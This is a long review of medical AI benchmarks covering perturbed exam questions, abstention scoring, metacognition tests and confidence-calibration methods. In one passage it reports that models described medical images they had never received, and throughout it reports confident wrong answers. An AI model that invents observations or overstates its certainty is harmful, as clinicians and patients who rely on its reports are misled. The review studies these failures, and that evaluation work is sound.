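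With the image present, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The Microsoft researchers think this is because the image has more influence once the textual clues are gone. A simpler explanation is that the new options were easier to rule out for anyone who could see the image. Either way, the score rose by about 25 points although the image and the right answer had not changed. Doctors usually ask a model for a diagnosis without giving it a list of options, so neither score is a good estimate of how often it would be right for them.

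### Swapping the image

In the last test, the researchers kept the question and the options but replaced the image with one showing a disease originally listed among the wrong answers. A model that reads the image should switch to the new answer instead of repeating one it memorized with the original question. Accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

These models did not ignore the images. A model that always repeated the old answer would have scored zero on any question it had originally got right, but GPT-5 scored 51.7%. Its errors are harder to explain. The researchers used Google Image Search to find new images that looked similar to the originals, and checked that each matched its disease label. The originals were probably clear teaching examples, so the replacements may be harder to read.

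Individual cases support both explanations. When the researchers gave the dermatomyositis question an image of porphyria, a disorder that can also damage the skin, four of five models still answered dermatomyositis. They may have memorized the answer, or the two conditions may have looked alike. In another question, the original answer was Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain sits too low in the skull. The new image showed a cerebral aneurysm, and all five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. Memorization of the original answer cannot explain that error, so the new image may have confused the models.

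The older GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the new images than on the originals (41.7% against 36.7%), so the new images were not harder for every model. To measure the effect of memory, researchers would need to count how often each model kept its old answer and have doctors answer the same altered questions.

### How scoring can punish caution

GPT-4o had the lowest score on the 175 questions without images. It got six right (3.4%), far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it mostly declined to answer and said that it could not see an image. That was the appropriate response, but in an accuracy score it counts the same as a wrong diagnosis.

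The arithmetic favours guessing whenever a wrong answer costs nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none. Suppose instead that each wrong answer loses k points:

Average score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

If a wrong answer loses k points, answering raises a model's expected score only when p, its chance of being right, is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, if it is more than 90% sure. If GPT-5 answered all 175 questions under a one-point penalty, its 66 right and 109 wrong answers would give it −43 points. GPT-4o would overtake it as long as it gave fewer than 49 wrong answers and declined the rest.

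Adding an "Unknown" option did not make GPT-5 noticeably more cautious. The researchers substituted it for one wrong option and still counted the original diagnosis as the right answer. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. If it had never chosen "Unknown" and had divided its answers among the other options in the same proportions as before, its accuracy would have been about 45%, so it probably chose "Unknown" rarely.

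The Microsoft team's robustness score treats declining to answer inconsistently. The score averages five parts, each of which is 1 for a model with no measured weakness. One part falls when a model loses accuracy without the images on the full JAMA and NEJM sets. Another falls when a model scores above 20% without the images on the 175 questions. Declining to answer when the image is missing therefore lowers the first part but keeps the second from falling. By the team's formulas, the overall score is about 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was less accurate on all five of the study's benchmarks, so a hospital that chose between the two by robustness score alone would get the model that makes more mistakes on unaltered questions.

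Some models follow instructions to be cautious. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) told 13 models to hold back when unsure and measured how often they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, two of Google's Gemini models held back about 94% of the time, but three models with specialized medical training did so only 40% to 42% of the time. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini dropped from 91% in those languages to 25% in a group that included Swahili and Nepali. This measure has the opposite bias to accuracy, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

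### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 text-only MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, since removing the best treatment from a list can make the second-best one right. Sixty-eight questions passed. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes an example in which a newborn has an inward-turning foot that will usually correct itself. The original answer was "Reassurance", and without it, none of the remaining options is appropriate.

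All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four lost more, and Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table don't match on which model lost how much.

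Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on familiar answer patterns than on clinical reasoning. But a model can reason correctly and still choose a wrong option because it proceeds as if one of the listed answers must be right. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives two mathematical examples of this with GPT-5-mini. The researchers removed the right option, told the model there might be no valid one, and set the scoring at four points for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. In one example, the model calculated the same answer as before and then picked the closest remaining option. In the other, it found the correct value but then brought in a related mathematical result that led to one of the wrong options.

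Some of the drop in the medical test may therefore reflect reluctance to reject every option. That reluctance would still be a serious fault if a doctor asked which of three drugs to prescribe and none was suitable. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so it is also unclear how much of the drop is specific to language models. Bedi told Dolan that 68 questions from one exam do not give the full picture, and that a hospital would probably use a more sophisticated set-up.

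### Everyday wording, misspellings and patients' backgrounds

Patients describe symptoms in their own words and medical records contain typing errors, whereas a doctor will rarely meet a question with its right answer removed. MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 expert-checked questions, tests whether a model can recognize a medical question in everyday language and cope with a misspelling in a patient's record. It also covers fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that the 16 models tested consistently did better on conventional medical knowledge questions than on MedGuard's measures.

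Ghosh and colleagues tested a related weakness by adding a risk factor to a case, such as a family history, and then stating in the question that it did not apply, so the answer should stay the same. They scored how similar in meaning each model's two answers were, with 1 for a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini in widely used languages to 0.53 for Phi-4-mini in languages with little training data. A similarity score cannot distinguish harmless rewording from a new diagnosis, so these figures do not show how many patients would get different advice.

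MedGuard's fairness questions are perturbation tests too. The researchers wrote cases that differed only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, and asked each model to predict the risk of death in 50 questions and the cost of care in another 50. A model passed a question only if its prediction did not change. The average score for race was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5.

This is a strict standard, and not every change is an error. Men and women of the same age have different average risks of death, so a model could have a sound reason to give them different estimates. Other changes are harder to defend. UVA Research News also reports that in open-ended answers, models sometimes emphasized different parts of an identical medical history depending on the patient's background, which raised the estimated risk in some cases and lowered it in others.

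Unlike the study by Bedi and colleagues, this one included a human comparison. Five medical professionals each answered 200 of the questions and on average did better than the four models they were compared with, especially on fairness and resistance to manipulation. Adding instructions to behave safely improved the models' results only slightly and inconsistently.

### Do newer models do better?

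Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and the reasoning models in the study by Bedi and colleagues already lost less accuracy than the others. Later models might therefore withstand the same changes, but higher exam scores alone are not enough to establish this. In the Microsoft study, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on every question-answering benchmark but was slightly worse at writing chest X-ray reports. On a measure of how well a report's findings match the radiologist's, GPT-5 scored 0.140, GPT-4o 0.153, and a specialized model called MedVERSA 0.273.

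Removing the image still leaves newer models with most of their accuracy. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on general and medical benchmarks and calculated:

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were more vulnerable than the others. By the same formula, GPT-5 kept 84% on the NEJM questions and 96% on the JAMA ones. The score includes lucky guesses, so a model with 80% accuracy on five-option questions would keep a quarter of that accuracy by guessing at random. It also counts fair inferences from the text as shortcuts, so it exaggerates the use of shortcuts.

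The benchmarks are part of the problem. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus quotes the study's most extreme case, in which the researchers' own model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any images. A benchmark that allows this cannot show whether a model can read an X-ray. A separate concern is that the models described images they had never received, including signs of disease.

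The Spanish exams provide a cleaner test of GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models, which are unlikely to have seen the questions during training because the exams were new in January 2026. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found that the odds of a right answer were about a third as high on questions with images as on other questions, and about a ninth as high when they withheld the image. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get roughly 86% of the image questions right with the image and 68% without it, so the images helped, but the models could often answer correctly without them.

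The two researchers also looked for shortcuts in the wording of the Spanish questions. Always choosing the longest option would have got 34.6% of them right. But the researchers found no clear sign that the models did better on questions where such surface features pointed to the right answer. Their study did not replace options or swap images, and its models were no longer the strongest available by late 2026.

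## MetaMedQA: can language models recognise questions they cannot answer?

An accuracy score counts a refusal to answer as a mistake, which is why GPT-4o came last when the exam images were missing. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a benchmark built from multiple-choice medical questions in which declining to answer is sometimes correct. It tests metacognition, a model's knowledge of what it does and does not know.

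Some MetaMedQA questions leave the right answer out of the options, and the model should choose "none of the above". Its missing-answer recall is the share of these questions for which it does so. Other questions cannot be answered because they lack necessary information or concern something invented. For these, the model should choose "I don't know", and its unknown recall is the share for which it does so. The model also has to state its confidence in each answer. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, includes MetaMedQA as a set of 1,373 questions with six options each.

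Griot and colleagues tested twelve models. All had high accuracy on ordinary questions but serious weaknesses on the new measures, failing to recognise the limits of their knowledge and answering confidently when the correct answer was missing. The researchers concluded that the models lack essential metacognition.

That is a strong claim about models from 2024 or earlier, and "lack" suggests an ability that is either present or absent. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether models have genuine metacognition or reproduce memorized patterns. A benchmark can measure how often a model declines to answer when it should, which is what affects a patient, but it cannot settle which of these explanations is right.

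### A newer model on the same questions

In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* reported results on all 1,373 questions for two OpenAI models, the small, cheap GPT-4.1-nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
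| AUROC of confidence | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1-nano would have had a better Brier score (0.246 instead of 0.318) if it had stated 56.4% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer. GPT-5.5 scored slightly better than the 0.128 it would have got by always stating its own accuracy. Its confidence was also higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 82% of the time, so "lack" no longer describes it well.

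GPT-5.5 was still overconfident. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by about six points, which accounts for nearly all of its ECE. Its mean confidence in its roughly 207 wrong answers remained high. It also failed to recognise about a third of the questions whose correct answer was missing from the options and more than two-fifths of the unanswerable questions.

The reanalysis treats these as separate abilities because they have different requirements. A model must reject every listed diagnosis, including the most plausible, to recognise that the correct answer is missing. To recognise an unanswerable question, it must detect that the facts do not lead to an answer. A model can produce good confidence scores without doing either, since it can give its doubtful answers lower scores and still pick a diagnosis every time.

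The results give this view some support. GPT-4.1-nano was better at unanswerable questions than at missing answers, while GPT-5.5 was better at missing answers, so a single metacognition score would hide this difference. But two models from one company are weak evidence, and the measures all improved together, as they would if they all depended on one general ability.

A larger study, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), found that the wording of the opt-out option matters. It tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, one of them drawn from real cases in JAMA. With the right answer removed and three wrong ones left, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" 25% of the time when that was the option instead, no more often than random guessing would, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

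Any of the three options would have kept the model from giving a wrong answer. Removing the correct answer may have made the second-best one defensible, as it may have in the MedQA questions that Bedi and colleagues altered, but that does not explain why the model's choices changed with the wording.

Offering both "None of the above" and "I don't know" did not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" for fewer than 1% of the questions in each set, yet adding the option raised its share of wrong answers on the JAMA cases by three percentage points. Only four of the 17 models moved towards "I don't know" as the researchers had expected.

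### When information is missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replacing the right answer to each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The last column of the table shows the percentage of all questions that each model got wrong with a stated confidence above 80%.

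| Model | Declined | Mean confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | nearly 100% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 97% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 declined half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, so ranking the models by how often they decline would wrongly favour GPT-4o. If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence of 80% or less to a clinician, it would catch about 77% of GPT-5's errors on these questions and 31% of GPT-4o's. It would also refer many correct answers, because GPT-5's confidence averaged only 81% on the unaltered questions.

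The test is also less about missing clinical information than its title suggests. The researchers removed an answer but left the facts about the patient unchanged, so a model that had correctly worked out the diagnosis could reasonably reject the statement that the information was insufficient.

In a second test, the researchers left the questions intact but added warnings that details might be missing. Accuracy and confidence barely changed, which they interpreted as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the questions were complete, and GPT-5's confidence already matched its accuracy fairly well, so there was little reason for it to fall. A warning could help an overconfident model. The strongest warning cut GPT-4o-mini's confident errors from 24.8% to 16.2%.

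In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and delete the patient details needed to answer each question, then added an option to abstain. Human reviewers examined a sample and judged abstaining medically appropriate in 77.6% of cases. The tested model abstained in only 13.2% of those cases.

When the model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time. Machcha and colleagues take this to mean that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. But a model that abstained at random would have been right 77.6% of the time. The three percentages together imply that the model abstained in about 18% of the cases where an answer was appropriate, slightly more often than in the cases where abstaining was appropriate. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 49 cases, so this difference means little, but the result is no evidence that the model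 abstained more often when it should have.

The team also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets. Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than deleting essential facts did. This may be partly because a longer list of options leaves room for larger sets. The small effect of the deletions is more worrying, since a doctor who lost the decisive test result would normally become less sure.

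Doctors find some of these judgements difficult too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which the familiar response is wrong, including 53 that offer the choice to seek more information. In one question, a patient appears to be unconscious, and the right first step is to try to wake them. Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The researchers designed the questions to exploit models' habits, so the gap is weak evidence of how doctors and models compare on ordinary cases.

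Training can make confidence follow the evidence more closely. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, divided clinical cases into the history, physical examination, imaging and other tests. They gave a model different combinations for the same patient and had it answer repeatedly from each. The share of right answers for each combination became the training target for the model's confidence before it answered. If it was right 40% of the time from the history alone and 90% with the scan added, its confidence should rise from 40% to 90%.

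This training cut Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105 on real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases. Rescaling the original confidence takes less work and achieved most of that gain, bringing the score to 0.124. But rescaling left the AUROC of confidence at 0.686, whereas the training raised it to 0.844. The method defines "enough information" by whether this model can answer correctly, so developers would have to repeat the work for another model.

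### Revising a judgement

A doctor who lacks information usually gets more and then has to decide how much it should change their judgement. Medical schools test this skill with script concordance tests. A question might describe a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung, add that the patient's leg is not swollen, and ask how much more or less likely this makes a clot, with "no change" as one of the options.

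There is no single right answer, so examiners compare each response with an expert panel's answers. Usually, the panel's most popular answer earns a full mark and the others earn part of one. If six of ten experts choose "slightly less likely" and three choose "no change", then "no change" earns half a mark.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a public benchmark of 750 such questions from ten datasets. The researchers compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). In the published version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, with 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models matched or outperformed students on several of the exams, but did worse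 than senior residents and attending physicians.

Models chose the extreme answers too often and failed to recognise when new information should not change their assessment. Models trained to reason at length were especially prone to strong, definite answers, and o1-preview scored lower than the older GPT-4o.

Reasoning models can still be good at diagnosis. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study in Science in which o1 outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks. On 143 published case conferences, o1's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time. Those cases have a known final diagnosis, whereas a script concordance test is scored by agreement with experts about a small step towards a diagnosis. The experts can also be wrong, in which case a model that correctly disagreed would lose marks.

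### What declining should cost

A model can also decline too often. Each time it does, the patient waits or a clinician has to do the work. Abstaining more often is not a reliable sign of better judgement either. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared physicians with language models as markers of clinical answers. Physicians abstained more on harder questions, but the two models that agreed with them most never abstained. The study recommends judging agreement and coverage together.

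The penalty rule described for exam questions can be extended to charge for declining as well. Suppose a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b, and declining loses c. A model with a probability p of being right should answer when

p > (b − c) / (a + b).

A hypothetical model is given 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, 75% on each of another 20 and 40% on each of the remaining 20. The table shows its expected score if it answers everything or declines the questions it is least sure of.

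| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score with a = 3, b = 1, c = 0 | Score with a = 1, b = 4, c = 0 | Score with a = 1, b = 4, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 80 | 20 | **220** | 0 | 0 |
| Declines the 40% group | 72 | 8 | 208 | 40 | **30** |
| Declines the 40% and 75% groups | 57 | 3 | 168 | **45** | 25 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Confidence below which declining is better | | | 25% | 80% | 70% |

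With a penalty of four points, deducting half a point for declining lowers the threshold from 80% to 70%, so the model should answer the 75% group. Calibration matters because the model has to compare its confidence with a fixed threshold. If its stated confidence were 90% for the 75% group, it would answer those questions under the middle rule and score 40 instead of 45.

Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training uses the first rule, which is too lenient to test whether a model can recognise questions it cannot answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four models small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. Across 1,552 questions, even the lowest-confidence tenth of each model's answers were right 30% to 45% of the time, above the 25% threshold. The models therefore gained nothing by declining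 to answer, although their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.80.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues point out that a wrong recommendation in a clinic can do far more harm than a deferral, which pushes the threshold towards 100%. The right penalty also varies with the question, because missing meningitis is worse than misnaming a harmless rash. A benchmark can allow for this by reporting error rates and coverage at several thresholds, and how often the model declined questions it could have answered correctly.

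## Simulated consultations: 27 ways to measure a language model's confidence

Exam questions give a language model all the facts at once, but in a consultation they emerge gradually, and the doctor has to keep deciding whether to name a diagnosis or ask another question. A model in the doctor's role needs a confidence score that stays low when it has little information about the patient. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, built a benchmark of simulated consultations and used it to compare 27 ways of producing such a score.

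### Revealing a case step by step

The benchmark has 583 cases from three collections. DDXPlus supplies 171 synthetic patients, whose records GPT-4.1 rewrote as conversations with a doctor. MediTOD supplies 231 doctor–patient dialogues. The other 181 are MedQA exam cases without the answer options, so the model has to name the diagnosis itself.

The model first receives 1% of a case, in practice a single exchange or sentence, and then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. At each step it makes a diagnosis, and each method scores the model's confidence in that diagnosis. The researchers tested Llama-3.1, an open model whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and GPT-4.1, a closed one. The accuracy of both rose in a nearly straight line as they received more information.

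Ren and colleagues first calculated the correlation between accuracy and confidence over the six steps. Because accuracy rises so steadily, even a count of the words in the conversation so far would correlate with it almost perfectly, yet would hardly distinguish one patient's diagnosis from another's at the same step. The AUROC of confidence is more useful because it tests whether right diagnoses get higher scores than wrong ones. On DDXPlus, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy but an AUROC of 0.68.

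### Three kinds of confidence score

Ten of the 27 methods use token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In an example from the benchmark, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers "appendicitis". It writes the word in three tokens, with probabilities of 32%, 97% and almost 100%. The simplest method averages the three probabilities and gets 76%.

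That average is too high, because nearly all the uncertainty was in the first token. Once the model had written "append", the rest of the word was almost certain. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31%, the probability the model gave to the whole word. Averaging is more misleading for long medical terms. In another case, the model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which takes five tokens. The first token was very uncertain, but the average probability was 75%.

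Thirteen methods measure how well the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. For the patient with stomach pain, ten of 15 answers were appendicitis, three were acute gastroenteritis and two were viral gastroenteritis. Using the share of the most common answer as the measure, the model's confidence is 67%.

Semantic entropy takes account of all the answers and groups those with the same meaning. In the procedure described in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and puts them in one group if both do. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

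H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose ten sampled diagnoses include seven of gastroenteritis, two of appendicitis and one of urinary infection:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Grouping makes a large difference. If three of the seven answers had read "stomach flu" and the software had counted those three as a different answer from the other four, the entropy would have been 1.28.

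*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies the method to lists of possible diagnoses and divides the entropy by the maximum possible for that number of groups. The example would then score 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drawback is that an even split between two diagnoses scores 1, the same as ten different answers.

A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. If it repeats one wrong diagnosis ten times, the entropy is zero. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who has so far mentioned only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all plausible, but a model biased towards flu by its training may answer "flu" nearly every time.

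The remaining four methods ask the model to judge its own answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. When the model explained its reasoning first, it rated the "uncertainty" of its appendicitis answer at 60, which Ren and colleagues counted as a confidence of 60, so even a plain number can be ambiguous. Stated numbers are also coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, reports that the model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a standard non-medical test and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. A hospital could not use such a score to pick out the least certain tenth of cases.

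| Kind of score | Methods tested | Methods that need only the model's answers | Confidence in appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10 | 0 | 76% |
| Agreement between answers | 13 | 8 | 67% |
| Stated confidence | 4 | 3 | 60% |

The other 16 methods need the model's internal probabilities, which companies often do not provide for closed models. Ren and colleagues count semantic entropy among these 16 because their version weights each group by the probability of its answers. The version calculated above needs only the answers, so a hospital could use it with a closed model, but it would have to ask every question ten times.

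### No family wins everywhere

For each kind of method, the table shows the AUROC of the one Ren and colleagues present as the best. It also includes their own method, MedConf.

| Model and cases | Token probabilities | Agreement | Stated confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.796 |
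| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.690 |

Apart from MedConf, stated confidence did best on both sets of conversations and worst on the exam cases. Individual methods varied even more. For Llama-3.1, the average entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but 0.50, no better than chance, on DDXPlus.

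Ren and colleagues attribute the unevenness to medicine's long technical terms and its mix of common and rare diseases. That may explain some individual errors, but the token methods did best on the exam cases, which also contain many technical terms. The scores may also measure different things, in which case the best one depends on what kind of mistake a model tends to make. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such scores on non-medical tasks. Stated confidence rose with token probability in 15 of 16 set-ups, but its link with low entropy was weaker and often reversed.

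None of the three kinds directly checks whether the patient has provided enough information. A model that diagnoses food poisoning in a patient with stomach pain and a fever may be right, but the same symptoms also fit appendicitis, and a careful doctor would ask more questions before settling on either.

### MedConf: checking the diagnosis against the evidence

MedConf is meant to measure this missing part. After the model makes a diagnosis, software retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical texts and Wikipedia. The model turns them into a list of expected findings, each of strong, moderate or weak importance. It then marks each finding as supported, missing or contradicted, based on what the patient has reported, and gives a final score from 0 to 100.

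For the patient with suspected appendicitis, the list had eight items. Nausea and fever were supported, and the other six were missing, including pain and tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen. The score was 30. No fixed formula turns the list into the score. The model still states the number itself, but with the list of evidence to refer to.

Ren and colleagues also used the scores to control a simulated consultation, in which the model kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold. With the average token probability, it stopped after about five utterances and was right 24% of the time. With stated confidence, it stopped after 25 utterances and was right 36% of the time, and with MedConf it reached the same accuracy in 18. Even 36% is too low for clinical use. The comparison also depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose, since a higher one might have prevented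 the token method from stopping so early.

MedConf has the highest AUROC in every row of the table, but its developers also built the benchmark and chose the methods to compare it with, and they designed MedConf after seeing how other methods failed on the same cases. Its average lead over the best other method shown is about 0.05. The paper gives MedConf's AUROC for Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus as 0.722 in the main comparison and 0.772 in the analysis of its components, a discrepancy as large as that lead. An independent test on new cases would be better evidence of how MedConf compares with the other methods.

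MedConf's design also has weaknesses. It checks the evidence for one diagnosis without comparing it with the evidence for others, even though symptoms such as nausea and fever support both appendicitis and gastroenteritis. A correct diagnosis would also get a low score if the patient had an unusual form of the disease.

### The same model in different specialties

Average results can hide large differences between fields of medicine. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, from cardiology to occupational therapy. They compared semantic entropy, stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers to each question, did best overall.

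The most accurate models did not always have the most useful confidence. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC overall, although it was among the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it got only 51% of questions right but separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any larger model in the comparison. In children's medicine, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%) but worse calibrated.

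Testoni and Calixto also used semantic entropy to measure GPT-4.1's confidence. The AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, although GPT-4.1's accuracy was about 90% or higher in all three. A hospital that referred GPT-4.1's least certain answers would therefore catch errors less reliably in gastroenterology than in cardiology. In speech and language pathology, GPT-4.1 answered 31% of the questions correctly and the AUROC was 0.50. All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% there, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the questions may be flawed.

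The paper reports almost perfect calibration for GPT-4.1 in that specialty, with an average of 0.016 for the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. This figure cannot be correct, because the Brier score alone must be about 0.21 or more when a model is right 31% of the time and its confidence is uninformative.

Asking every question ten times takes a lot of time and computation. For two models that write out their reasoning, Testoni and Calixto tried a score that needs only one answer. It is based on the length of the reasoning, the number of questions it contains, and how often the word "Wait" appears. On the common specialties, this score had an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for the average token probability. For the other model, s1.1-32B, it was no better than a score based on token probabilities.

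### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, also works on language models if their internal scores are available. With a raw score zₖ for each option k of a multiple-choice question, the softmax formula gains a divisor T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the raw scores for four options are 20, 10, 5 and 0. With T = 1, the first option has a probability above 99.99%. With T = 8.7, its probability is 63%, but it is still the chosen answer. Developers find T by trying values on questions with known answers and keeping the one that makes those answers most probable.

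Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, applied this to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, which was extended for Arabic. Qwen's raw confidence was above 99% for more than two-thirds of the English questions, and Qwen got 66% of those right. The last column of the table gives the average share of answer options that a conformal prediction set included at a 90% target.

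| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC of confidence | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 | 63% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 | 78% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 | 86% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 | 89% |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error but was much less helpful for identifying which answers to trust. After scaling, almost all of Jais's Arabic answers had a confidence of roughly 30%, close to its overall accuracy, so its ECE was low for the same reason as model A's in the earlier three-model example. Scaling also left the AUROC unchanged, because Mariya measured confidence by the gap between the top two raw scores, and dividing every gap by the same number does not change their order.

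The prediction sets met their target in every setting, but they were informative only where the model was fairly accurate. For Jais on the Arabic questions, they contained 89% of the options on average, barely fewer than the 90% that random selection would need to reach the target. Answering only the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident cut Qwen's error rate on the English questions from 44% to 10%, but cut Jais's on the Arabic questions only from 69% to 54%. The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, so differences between one model's results on the two sets are not evidence about the languages themselves.

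### Questions about medical images

Overconfidence is common when the question comes with an image. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits in which models reading brain MRI scans stated an average confidence of between 82% and 97% in their wrong answers. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight general-purpose models on questions about radiology images and measured confidence by the agreement between 20 answers. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning of a penalty for errors reliably helped.

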